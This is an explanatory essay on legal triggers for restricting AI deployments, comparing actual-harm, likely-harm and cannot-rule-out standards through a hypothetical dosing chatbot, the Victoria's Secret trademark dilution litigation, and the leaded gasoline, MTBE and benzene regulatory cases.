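# Actual Harm or Likely Harm: When the Law May Restrict an AI Deployment

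## What a harm standard is made of

Before a government agency or a court may restrict a product, the law usually requires it to establish something about harm, and this requirement is called the trigger. Under an actual-harm standard, the authority must prove that the product has already injured someone. Under a likely-harm standard, it must show that future injury is probable enough, whether or not anyone has been injured yet. A few laws contain a cannot-rule-out standard, which allows a restriction when nobody can show that serious harm will not occur. All three standards are much older than artificial intelligence. They developed in the law of trademarks, pollution, consumer goods and medicines, and legislators and judges are now applying them to AI systems.

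Legal writers often distinguish between "harm" and "risk". Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, notes that the legal system normally treats harm as something that has already happened. Risk lies in the future, falls on populations rather than named people, and is often hard to trace to a cause. The words are less helpful as labels for whole laws. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, call the EU's AI Act risk-based and Canada's proposed AI act harm-based, but they use "harm-based" to mean that the Canadian bill sorted systems by the level of harm at stake. A regulator could apply a law of that kind long before any injury occurs, so one has to read the conditions that trigger a law to know what it allows.

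An invented case shows how much the wording of a harm standard matters. A company launches a chatbot that answers questions about blood thinners, drugs that prevent clots but cause internal bleeding when the dose is too high. The chatbot handles a million conversations a year. University researchers simulate 10,000 conversations, and it recommends a dangerous dose in 30 of them. Nobody knows how often real patients would follow such advice, but the researchers guess that one in 300 of those who receive it would suffer a serious bleed. If they are right, each conversation carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury, and the chatbot will injure about ten people a year.

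A month after launch, one user is in hospital with a bleed. He had also started taking ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding by itself, and his doctors estimate a 40% chance that the chatbot caused the bleed. The company's own safety tests were inconclusive.

The same evidence can lead to three different outcomes, depending on the legal standard. If the regulator must show that the chatbot has caused an injury, it can do nothing. If it must show that the chatbot is likely to cause injury, it has a decent case. If the company must rule out serious harm, the chatbot comes off the market.

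### The parts of a trigger

Legislators have to decide what counts as harm, but they often leave it vague. A bleed counts under any law, but a week of needless fear after a wrong answer might not. Kaminski quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who finds that courts want harm to be "visceral and vested", meaning a palpable physical injury or financial loss that has already occurred. People who catalogue AI incidents count more kinds of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories that include psychological harm and epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe).

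Most triggers also set a minimum severity. For instance, the rule on unfair business practices in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* covers only "substantial" injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. How severe a harm must be can depend on how likely it is. *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a ruling on leaded gasoline by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a danger can be either a small chance of great harm or a high chance of lesser harm.

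The threshold probability is the chance of harm above which the authority may act. It means little unless the standard also specifies whether the risk is measured per user or across all users, and over what period. For a single user of the chatbot, the chance of injury is 1 in 100,000 per conversation, which nobody would call likely. Across all users, the researchers guess that the chance of at least one serious injury is about 17% in a week, 57% in a month and more than 99.99% in a year. A lawyer for the company will cite the risk to a single user, a lawyer for the regulator will cite the risk across all users over a year, and both will have calculated correctly. Even if the researchers are correct, there is a 43% chance of no serious injury in the first month, so a month without one would prove little about the risk.

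It also matters who judges whether a harm standard has been met. This may be an agency, a judge, a jury or, under a voluntary policy, the developer itself. Often one body decides and another reviews the decision. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission orders a company to stop an unfair practice, the company can ask a court of appeals to review the order. The court must accept the commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them, so in practice the commissioners decide the facts.

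The next part is the measure, which is what the authority may do once it has met the trigger. It might demand tests, require a warning, impose safeguards or order a shutdown. Lawmakers and courts tend to accept weaker evidence for lighter measures. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, the judges let the agency order safety testing of a chemical on a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, which would be a very low bar for a ban. A regulator with that power could order the chatbot company to find out how many patients follow bad advice, which nobody in the dispute knows. Measures can also be optional or compulsory. A law under which the regulator "shall" act removes the room for doubt and delay that "may" leaves.

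### Five wordings, from hardest to easiest to meet

Statutes and policies are worded a good deal differently, but most triggers resemble one of five phrases. The table shows how each one applies to the chatbot.

| Wording | What the regulator must show | Likely result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "has caused" | The chatbot has already injured someone | No restriction: the only known case has two possible causes |
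| "imminent" | Serious injury is close at hand | Unclear: a 17% chance within a week, near certainty within a year |
| "is likely to cause" | Serious injury is probable, whatever the date | A restriction, if the one-in-300 guess holds up and the regulator counts across all users |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | A reasonable person would expect danger, given the tests and sensible inference from them | A restriction, even if the regulator cannot defend the guess in detail |
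| "cannot be ruled out" | Nobody has demonstrated safety | A restriction |

The order is only approximate, because "imminent" is partly about time and a certain harm can still be too distant to qualify. Courts have also read the word more loosely than everyday usage suggests. The D.C. Circuit described "imminent hazard", a phrase from pesticide law, as more rigorous than "endanger", but recalled that it had accepted a substantial likelihood of serious harm "during the year or two" that a full proceeding takes. The chatbot qualifies on that reading, which makes sense given the phrase's purpose. The phrase governed interim restrictions, which take effect before the authority has fully heard the case, and the question was whether people would suffer in the meantime.

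"Endanger" requires only a risk of harm. The same court pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through unscathed, so a regulator can be right about a danger even if no injury ever follows.

Two kinds of precaution are often confused at the bottom of the scale. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which representatives of 178 nations signed, provides that a lack of scientific certainty should not stop states from taking cost-effective measures against environmental risks. Percival's *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* gives this as the standard statement of the principle. It only removes uncertainty as an excuse for waiting. Kaminski describes a much more demanding reading, which requires regulation until it is clear that no danger of serious harm exists and so amounts to a cannot-rule-out standard.

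The clearest AI example of that wording comes from a company's own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of safeguards, which it calls the ASL-3 Standard. It had not determined that the model needed them, but acted because it "could not rule out the need". *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the accompanying announcement, explains that the policy allowed the company to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The measure was mild, since the company added protections and still released the model. A loose trigger is much easier to accept when it leads to a safeguard than when it leads to a ban.

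Each wording also admits a different kind of evidence. *Understanding AI Harms*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, arranges AI harms on a scale. Occurred harms have already happened, as when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Probable harms involve a known weakness in a system already in use. Implied harms rest on indirect evidence. In a 2020 study, for example, researchers trained an AI on common X-ray datasets and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients, which suggests, but does not prove, that commercial systems built on the same data do so too. Speculative harms depend on systems that do not exist, such as an AI that controls American nuclear weapons.

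Only harm that has already occurred satisfies "has caused". The X-ray study might well support a finding that danger is reasonably anticipated, but hardly that it is imminent. CSET uses "probable" to describe the state of the evidence, not a chance above one half, so the chatbot falls in the "probable" category whether it will injure ten people a year or none.

### How probable, and how sure

Every trigger contains two percentages, even when the legislature states neither. The threshold probability is how likely injury must be to meet the trigger, and the standard of proof is how sure the regulator or judge must be that the trigger has been met. People often confuse the two. For example, the U.S. Code puts the "likely to cause" test for unfair practices in a subsection headed "Standard of proof", though nothing in that subsection concerns how sure the commissioners must be.

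Suppose engineers have studied the chatbot's update system and are 95% sure that there is a 2% chance each year of a faulty update that would give every user a wrong dose for a day. The doctors are 40% sure that the chatbot has already hurt the man in hospital. The regulator must be more than 50% sure of whatever the law requires.

If the law allows a restriction when the yearly chance of mass injury is at least 1%, the regulator can act on the update problem, even though the engineers expect no mass injury in 98 years out of 100. If the law requires a past injury, the regulator cannot act on the hospital case, even though there is a 40% chance that the chatbot has already put someone in hospital. A law can combine a high standard of proof with a low threshold, or the reverse.

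Keeping the two apart can let the regulator restrict one chatbot but not another that is more likely to cause mass injury, which looks perverse. Suppose the regulator is 40% sure that a rival chatbot has a 50% yearly chance of causing mass injury, and otherwise believes it harmless. The rival's overall chance of causing mass injury is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, compared with 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%, for the original chatbot. Yet the regulator may restrict the original and not the rival, because it is only 40% sure that the rival exceeds the 1% limit. The best defence is that a 40% belief in a huge danger may be little more than a hunch, and the standard of proof forces the regulator to find evidence before it acts. The strength of that defence depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive.

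Science and law use different standards of proof. In the gasoline case, the manufacturers wanted the agency to rely on scientific fact alone. The judges replied that scientists typically insist on 95% certainty, while an ordinary civil suit requires 51%. The comparison is statistically loose (a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time does not make each positive result 95% likely to be true), but the legal point stands that an agency may act on weaker evidence than a scientific journal would require. In a later case about benzene, the lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court combined a standard of proof with a threshold of risk. The workplace safety agency had to show that it was "more likely than not" that long-term exposure presented a "significant risk". "More likely than not" is the standard of proof, and "significant" is the threshold, which the justices declined to turn into a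 fixed number.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI are meaningless, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). If they are right, a likely-harm standard can't be applied to such cases. In 1975, two contributors to a law review were already disagreeing over whether regulators must quantify a risk before acting on it, though both accepted that regulation should be preventive. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weak for the blood-thinner chatbot, because a few months of follow-up would replace the guess with a measurement.

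When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines which side loses. Neither the regulator's case against the chatbot nor the company's case for it is complete, so the chatbot stays online if the regulator bears the burden and goes offline if the company does. In the benzene case, the agency had presumed that no level of exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. The lead opinion rejected that policy because it shifted the burden to industry.

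Placing the burden of proof on the maker is a heavy demand. To be 95% sure that serious injuries occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the maker would have to follow about 300,000 conversations through to their outcomes and find no serious injuries. Regulators require similar evidence from drug makers, who must run experiments and obtain a licence based on the results before selling a drug. Carpenter (2024) examined whether such a system would suit the most advanced AI and thought a simple version would fit badly, partly because it is hard to say what the "product" is and partly because the possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probability.

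### Two errors and two kinds of harm

A false alarm is a restriction on something safe. If the regulator withdraws the chatbot and it later turns out that pharmacists would have caught every bad dose, patients will have lost a useful source of advice for nothing.

A missed harm is a failure to restrict something dangerous. If the researchers' guess was right and the regulator leaves the chatbot online while it looks for a case it can prove, about ten people a year will suffer a serious bleed. Moving down the table of wordings reduces missed harms but increases false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

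Diffuse harm is injury spread so thinly over many people that it shows up only as a change in a rate, and nobody can trace any single case to the product. MIT gives the example of workers losing their jobs to AI, which its tracker misses because it rates incidents one at a time. Courts faced the same difficulty with toxic chemicals. Gold's *Causation in Toxic Torts* describes injuries that stay latent for years, have several possible causes and occur at a background rate among people with no apparent exposure.

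Sudden harm is large injury preceded by few or no smaller injuries. An AI model that can help a novice make a biological weapon might hurt nobody for years and then contribute to thousands of deaths within weeks. Under an actual-harm standard, the regulator would have no admissible evidence until those deaths occurred.

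## Trademark law: one dispute decided under both standards

Courts seldom decide the same dispute under two different harm standards, but American trademark law has one such case. Victoria's Secret, the lingerie chain, sued a small shop in Kentucky over its name, and in 2003 it lost in the Supreme Court because it had not proved actual harm. Congress then rewrote the statute so that likely harm was enough. The chain won in 2008 and again on appeal in 2010, with almost the same evidence.

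The claim was for dilution, which means weakening a famous trademark by using a similar one, even if no buyer confuses the two. Dilution by blurring makes a mark less distinctive. If a drug company sold Buick aspirin, for example, people would no longer associate the name only with cars. Dilution by tarnishment gives a mark unpleasant associations, as when a pornographic website uses the name Barbie.

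Dilution, like diffuse harm, is hard to observe. Frank Schechter, whose 1927 article brought the idea into American law, described a "gradual whittling away" of a mark's hold on the public mind. One brand of aspirin named Buick would hardly hurt the carmaker's reputation, and serious damage would take many such uses over many years. Thrash, in *Victoria's Secret Is Not Safe with the Supreme Court*, says only that the public's association of a mark with one source will "theoretically" diminish over time. A famous brand with growing sales may show no loss, and if its sales fall, the cause could just as well be a poor product.

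Massachusetts passed the first state law against dilution in 1947, and about 25 states had one by 1995. These laws let a judge stop a use that created a "likelihood" of dilution. The federal act of 1995 instead covered a use that "causes dilution". If the owner of a famous mark proved its case, it usually got an injunction, a court order to stop using the name. The owner could get money only if the other side had acted wilfully.

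### The circus and the crackers

Federal appeals courts soon disagreed about what "causes" meant. Gearing (2004), in *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue, Inc*, counts two courts that required proof of actual dilution and four that accepted a likelihood of dilution.

The Fourth Circuit gave the strictest reading in *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows v. Utah Division of Travel Development* (1999). The circus had advertised itself as "The Greatest Show on Earth" since 1872, and Utah promoted its skiing as "The Greatest Snow on Earth". For the circus's survey, interviewers in seven shopping malls asked people to complete the phrase "The Greatest _____ on Earth". In Utah, where the rival slogan appears on licence plates, 46% wrote "show" and thought of the circus, compared with 41% elsewhere. The trial judge saw no sign that the state had weakened the circus's mark, and the appeals court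 agreed.

The survey didn't prove that the slogan was harmless, since people in Utah might have known the circus even better without the licence plates. But the circus had to prove harm, so the doubt counted against it. The judges required proof of actual economic harm and refused to presume it from the similarity of the two slogans. They wrote that a mark can lose its power for many reasons, and that an imitation might even strengthen the original by drawing attention to it.

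The Second Circuit took the opposite view in a dispute over cheese crackers. Nabisco planned to sell a mix that included a goldfish shape, which Pepperidge Farm already used for its crackers, and the court ruled for Pepperidge Farm before the mix went on sale. According to Gearing, the judges reasoned that a trademark owner who had to wait for harm would usually never be compensated for it. They thought waiting would also hurt a company with a new brand, because it could not get a ruling on whether the brand was lawful until it had spent heavily on the launch.

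### The shop in Kentucky

Victor and Cathy Moseley opened a shop called Victor's Secret in Elizabethtown, Kentucky, in February 1998. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, they sold lingerie, adult videos, "adult novelties" and many other goods. An army colonel at nearby Fort Knox saw their advertisement and was offended because he thought they were using a respectable brand to sell "unwholesome, tawdry merchandise". He sent a copy to Victoria's Secret, which demanded that they change the name. The Moseleys changed it to Victor's Little Secret, and the company sued. Victoria's Secret had more than 750 stores and annual sales above $1.5 billion, while the Moseleys had no employees.

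In 2000 the trial judge barred the Moseleys from using either name, and the shop became Cathy's Little Secret. The Sixth Circuit upheld the order, reasoning that people who heard "Victor's Little Secret" would automatically think of the famous chain.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. State laws referred to a likelihood of dilution, but the federal statute used the word "causes", so the trademark owner had to show that some dilution had already occurred. The owner did not have to show lost sales or profits, and the justices rejected the Fourth Circuit's stricter language on that point. A survey was not always necessary either, because circumstantial evidence might be enough, most obviously when the two marks were identical.

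For marks that were merely similar, however, a mental association did not prove dilution. A driver who sees a Utah licence plate may think of the circus without connecting the circus with skiing. The colonel had linked the two shops, but he thought no less of Victoria's Secret. The company's marketing expert had described the brand's value but said nothing about how the Moseleys had affected it. The company's lawyers objected that dilution was expensive and difficult to prove, but the justices answered that the company still had to prove it.

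The Department of Justice's brief, *Moseley v. V Secret*, had recommended much the same reading and suggested how to collect the evidence. Researchers could ask people to rate Victoria's Secret from 1 for tasteless to 9 for tasteful. If those who knew of the Moseleys' shop gave lower ratings than those who did not, a court might infer dilution. Such a survey would work better against a national rival than against a strip-mall shop that few people outside Elizabethtown had heard of. Under an actual-harm standard, a small user may escape liability because its effect is too small to measure, even if a hundred like it would do real damage.

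The brief's answer to this problem was to have the trademark office predict dilution and the courts wait for some evidence of damage. Since 1999 the US trademark office had been able to refuse registration to a mark that "would cause dilution" once in use. Justice Kennedy joined the ruling but wrote separately that the owner of a threatened mark should not be "forced to wait until the damage is done".

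### A new statute and the same colonel

The International Trademark Association had filed a brief supporting Victoria's Secret, *Victor Moseley and Cathy Moseley d/b/a Victor's Little Secret v. V Secret* (2002), and after the ruling it led a campaign to change the law. Its representative told Congress that by the time an owner could measure and prove the damage, an injunction would be far less effective. The Trademark Dilution Revision Act of 2006 made the change the association sought, and an owner can now stop a use that is "likely to cause" dilution, whether or not there is any "actual economic injury".

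The Intellectual Property Owners Association (2012) notes that the act also defined blurring and tarnishment, which the 1995 statute had not mentioned. For blurring, it lists six factors that a judge may consider:

- how similar the two marks are;
- how distinctive the famous mark is;
- how exclusively its owner uses it;
- how widely people recognise it;
- whether the newcomer intended an association with it;
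- whether anyone has actually made that association.

None of the six factors directly measures whether the famous mark has become weaker or is about to. The act's definition of blurring requires an association that "impairs the distinctiveness" of the mark, but a judge working through the factors could easily lose sight of that requirement. The act lists no factors for tarnishment and only defines it, as an association that "harms the reputation" of the famous mark.

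The Sixth Circuit left the Moseleys' case untouched for more than four years after the Supreme Court's ruling, so the case was still open when the act took effect. The trial judge had to apply the new law because an injunction governs future conduct. The couple never got their shop's name back, and Tushnet (2008) observes in *Secret sharer* that the delay undid their Supreme Court victory.

In *V Secret Catalogue, Inc. v. Moseley* (Western District of Kentucky, 2008), the judge who had ruled against the Moseleys in 2000 considered the case afresh. He rejected the blurring claim even though most of the six factors favoured Victoria's Secret, because the colonel had known that the shop was unconnected to the company and the company had chosen not to gather more evidence. He ruled for Victoria's Secret on tarnishment because the colonel's disgust suggested that the company's reputation was likely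 to suffer.

That second finding is hard to defend. J. Thomas McCarthy, who wrote a leading treatise on trademarks, called it "very troubling" in a guest blog post, *A First Look by Tom McCarthy* (2010), because the Supreme Court had found no tarnishment in the same testimony. The trial judge explained that the justices had been looking for actual dilution, while he was looking for likely dilution. But if the only known witness still thought well of Victoria's Secret, his testimony is weak evidence that others will come to think less of it.

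The Sixth Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one in *V Secret Catalogue, Inc. v. Moseley* (2010), but for different reasons. The majority cited at least eight cases in which courts had found that a sex-related use tarnished a famous mark. It derived "a kind of rebuttable presumption, or at least a very strong inference" from these cases and the history of the new act. Anyone who sold sex-related goods under a name that clearly evoked a famous mark now had to produce evidence that tarnishment was unlikely, such as a survey or expert testimony. The Moseleys had produced none. The majority conceded that the harm to Victoria's Secret was "somewhat speculative".

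It also wrote that the parties had introduced no new evidence since 2003. This was almost correct. The trial judge had accepted an updated affidavit from a Victoria's Secret executive about sales, advertising and the brand's "sexy and playful" image, but nobody had added evidence that any customer thought less of the company.

The evidence of harm stayed the same, but two parts of the law changed. Congress replaced an actual-harm standard with a likely-harm standard, and the Sixth Circuit then moved much of the burden of producing evidence to the defendants. Judge Karen Nelson Moore accepted the first change but dissented from the second. She thought Congress had made harm easier to prove but still required the trademark owner to prove it. She read "likely" to mean probable rather than possible, and thought people who disliked the Moseleys' shop were at least as likely to blame only the Moseleys,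 as the colonel had.

In Moore's view, the Moseleys would have won under either standard. The case therefore shows less about the word "likely" than the results alone suggest, because the 2010 majority relied on its presumption to make up for missing evidence. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, as FKKS's *Supreme Court Won't Disturb New Test for Trademark "Dilution" Claims* (2011) reported.

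### Confusion and irreparable harm

In ordinary trademark infringement cases, likelihood has been enough for much longer. The owner must show that buyers are likely to be confused about who makes or sponsors a product. Judges weigh several factors, including how similar the marks are, how closely the products compete and how much care buyers take. Actual confusion is only one factor, so an owner can win before any buyer has made a mistake. The casebook *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2015) has separate sections on confusion over sponsorship and confusion that arises after a sale, which gives some idea of how far courts have extended the concept.

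The claimant still has to prove that confusion is likely, and McCarthy cites a 2004 Supreme Court decision under which that burden never shifts to the other side. Victoria's Secret lost its infringement claim against the Moseleys in 2000 because the trial judge found no evidence of actual confusion and no likelihood of it. A likely-harm standard can filter out weak claims when judges insist on evidence.

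Confusion is also easier to predict than dilution because people know what it looks like. A customer buys the wrong product or complains to the wrong company, and a survey can test how often that would happen. Dilution has no comparable event, and a judge who cannot describe the harm has no sound way to estimate its probability. Tushnet complains that courts use the word "likelihood" to avoid saying what dilution would be if it existed.

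Beebe (2015), in *Remedies*, explains that most courts have required trademark owners seeking an injunction to show both likely confusion and likely irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later payment could not put right. For decades, judges presumed this harm once the owner had shown likely confusion, on the theory that nobody can put a price on a lost reputation. In 2006, the Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a patent owner who proves infringement must still satisfy the usual test for an injunction. Several appeals courts concluded that the trademark presumption was no longer valid after that ruling and began to demand evidence of irreparable harm.

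Congress restored the presumption of irreparable harm in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. The presumption applies to dilution as well as infringement, and the defendant can rebut it. Together with the Sixth Circuit's presumption about sex-related goods, it could let the owner of a famous mark get an injunction without direct evidence that anyone's opinion of the brand had changed or would change.

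### The cost of acting early

Critics of the likely-harm standard fear that it lets large companies suppress harmless uses. The Fourth Circuit quoted an older worry that dilution laws would help trademark owners "monopolize language". The Moseleys' case partly supports this fear. The company suing them spent $55 million a year on advertising but did not pay for a survey, and the Moseleys, who had no employees, lost partly because they had not produced one. McCarthy also saw a threat to commercial speech, because judges were deciding which goods were too sexual to be associated with a brand that itself advertises "sexy little things".

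Supporters reply that an actual-harm standard protects each small user of a mark until the combined damage is too great to undo. They can also point to the law's exemptions for comparative advertising, news reporting and non-commercial use. This reply justifies acting when harm is likely, but does little to justify presuming that it is. Judges could act before harm occurs and still require owners to provide evidence that it is probable, as Moore and McCarthy wanted.

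This dispute offers only limited lessons for safety law, because dilution is a commercial loss and mistakes about it do fairly little harm. The Moseleys put up a new sign and kept selling much the same stock. People may die if a safety regulator waits too long, or lose access to a useful product altogether if it acts too soon.

The claimant, Victoria's Secret, was also a private company that knew its own brand, could afford research and stood to gain from the injunction. A judge therefore had good reason to expect proof from it and to distrust its predictions. People may not know that a chatbot has harmed them, and the developer may hold most of the relevant records. Leaving the whole burden of proof on the claimant is therefore easier to justify in a trademark case than in a safety case.

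## Environmental law: acting on danger before proof of injury

American environmental agencies usually bear the burden of proof, as Victoria's Secret did, but they have weaker evidence. The harm from pollution is often spread across many people, so an agency that had to identify the victims first would seldom act in time. The leading case on what an agency may prove instead is *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit's 1976 ruling on leaded gasoline.

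### The evidence on lead

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and by the early 1970s the additives used more than 250,000 tons of lead a year. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

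All sides agreed that lead is poisonous and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but they disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars. Most people took in more lead from food, and small children in old houses swallowed flakes of lead paint. Lead does the same damage in the bloodstream whatever its source, and researchers struggled to separate one source from another. The D.C. Circuit listed other obstacles. Everyone breathed some lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Emissions had been near their current level for only 15 to 20 years, while doctors feared the effects of lifetime exposure. Researchers also could not ethically speed up the work by giving volunteers harmful doses of lead.

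The EPA therefore relied on several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. It set its warning level at 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, half the level that the Public Health Service treated as unequivocal poisoning. It calculated that someone with an average diet could reach the warning level by breathing the air in parts of the largest cities. Two small clinical studies that accounted for the subjects' diets found roughly as much absorption as the calculations predicted. Surveys also found raised lead levels in people who worked near traffic, such as policemen and parking attendants.

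The agency hypothesized that children were swallowing lead from exhaust that had settled into street dust. About half of all children between one and three eat things that are not food. Dust in city streets averaged between 1,600 and 2,400 parts of lead per million, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200.

However, a survey of seven cities found that New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. The EPA answered that differences in diet could hide the effect of airborne lead when comparing cities, and that within a single city, people who breathed more lead did have more in their blood.

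### What "will endanger" required

The additive makers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Ethyl, one of the makers, added that harm must at least be probable. A three-judge panel struck down the rule in 1974, and the full court reinstated it by five votes to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, compared the phrase with a neighbouring section of the same act. That section let the EPA begin setting national air-quality standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health, which is an actual-harm standard. Congress had used a weaker word for fuel additives, and Wright assumed the choice was deliberate. He also rejected Ethyl's claim that harm must be probable, reasoning that danger depends on severity as well as probability. He accepted the EPA's reading of the phrase as "a significant risk of harm".

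His main precedent was *Reserve Mining* (1975), from the Eighth Circuit. A mining company was dumping waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, and several towns drank the water. Asbestos workers who inhaled such fibres developed cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing them was harmful. The judges called the theory that it was "acceptable but unproved" and still held that the waste endangered health. They ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time rather than at once. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer in Duluth, the largest of the towns, so the order may have been unnecessary, though cancers from asbestos can take decades to appear.

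The makers also argued that lead from gasoline could be restricted only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright replied that if the air adds 30 micrograms to a person's blood and food adds another 30, neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is a definite threat. He compared the makers' approach to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen. His answer matters for any diffuse harm with several causes, because without it each contributor could blame the others.

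Wright left the scientific judgment to the agency. The EPA could rely on trends, projections and incomplete data, though not on "hunches or wild guesses", and the court would check only that its decision had a rational basis. By the same logic, he wrote, the judges might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. Such a likely-harm standard lets an agency act early but does not ensure that it will. The EPA had spent nearly three years on the lead rule and finished it only after an environmental group won an order to decide within 30 days.

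### The dissent

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, wanted the EPA to show that gasoline added a measurable amount of lead to people's blood and that this amount, on top of the lead from other sources, caused a significant health hazard. He did not require the agency to identify victims, but he rejected the idea of assessing risks without facts, and he thought several links in the chain of evidence from the fuel tank to the bloodstream were guesswork. In his view, past harm was the best evidence of future harm, and drivers had been burning leaded gasoline for 50 years.

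Many government scientists agreed with him about the evidence. The White House science office told the EPA that lead in the air did not correlate with lead in the blood at the levels people normally encountered. Officials in the health, interior and commerce departments also thought the case was weak.

The agency then turned to newer studies that outsiders had little chance to criticise. Researchers in Newark, for instance, found no significant link between traffic and children's blood lead in May 1973 but found one by November, after adding more children to the study. Wilkey's objection to this was his best point, because an agency that may act on suggestive evidence should at least let its critics see that evidence first. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, would have sent the rule back for more comments and thought the EPA might then be able to justify it.

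Wilkey's reliance on past harm is less convincing. Fifty years without proof of injury is reassuring only if somebody could have detected the injury, and for most of that time nobody could separate a small effect of gasoline from the effects of food and paint.

Congress sided with the majority in 1977, replacing "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger." It put the new phrase in several parts of the act, including the air-quality section that had required an actual adverse effect. The House committee said it wanted to endorse the precautionary approach in *Ethyl*.

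### What happened to the lead, and what replaced it

The reduction in lead was a good test of the agency's theory. A national health survey measured lead in Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were reducing their use of lead. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average level had fallen by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre (almost the same unit as the EPA's), closely following the fall in gasoline lead. Pirkle and colleagues found in 1994 that the average had dropped to 2.8 by around 1990, and that the share of children under six with levels of 10 or more had fallen from 88% to 9%.

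The health rule deserves only part of the credit. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder, and new cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters. But the White House office had been wrong about the link between lead in the air and lead in blood.

The EPA had also set its warning level far too high. Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children in 2005 and found that IQ fell by about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter, by about two more between 10 and 20, and by roughly one more between 20 and 30. All of these losses occurred below the 40 micrograms that the additive makers had attacked as too cautious. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. That averages 2.6 points per person, a loss too small for a doctor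 to have traced to car exhaust in a single child.

Refiners still needed something to prevent knocking, and from 1979 some used a chemical called MTBE. Its use grew after 1990, when Congress required cleaner-burning gasoline with added oxygen in the most polluted cities. MTBE dissolves easily in water, breaks down slowly and gives water a taste like turpentine at a few parts per billion. In 1986, after gasoline leaked into wells in Maine, scientists there recommended that refiners stop using MTBE or that stations store it only in tanks with a second barrier against leaks.

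Regulators did not act on the warning in time. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, closed wells contaminated with MTBE that had supplied about half of its drinking water. The EPA announced in 2000 that it would seek to ban MTBE under the law on toxic chemicals, but it never did. State bans and the repeal of the oxygen requirement in 2005 ended the use of MTBE in American gasoline. In 2013 a jury ordered ExxonMobil to pay New Hampshire $236 million over contaminated groundwater. There is still little evidence that MTBE makes people ill, and most of the damage was that it made water too unpleasant to drink.

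The Clean Air Act was a poor tool against this danger, however low its threshold. Its section on fuel additives covered exhaust emissions, but MTBE leaked from storage tanks. Congress did not add water pollution to that section until 2005. The act required the EPA to check that a replacement would not be equally dangerous, but only when the agency prohibited an additive, and the lead rule only reduced the use of one. Even for a prohibition, the EPA had to consider only the replacement's emissions. When an agency restricts one product, it partly chooses the replacement, which it may know much less about.

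### Benzene and the need for a significant risk

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court limited an agency's power to regulate a risk without showing that the risk was large enough to matter. The case concerned benzene, a component of gasoline and a raw material for many chemicals. Studies had linked it to leukaemia in workers who breathed high concentrations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), and in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

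OSHA had not found that 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. Its best new evidence came from two factories in Ohio, where workers had developed the disease at at least five times the expected rate, but the report on them wrongly suggested that exposures had generally been no higher than 15 ppm. Because OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe, the actual risk at 10 ppm hardly mattered, and the agency set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. It invited comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

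The justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, reasoned that the law required safe workplaces and that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA itself had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the change would reduce it. The agency did not need scientific certainty or have to wait for deaths. Only four justices signed the central part of this reasoning. William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to OSHA. Lower courts and the agency have still treated the significant-risk test as law ever since.

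Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk. But he said a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling gasoline vapour that was 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

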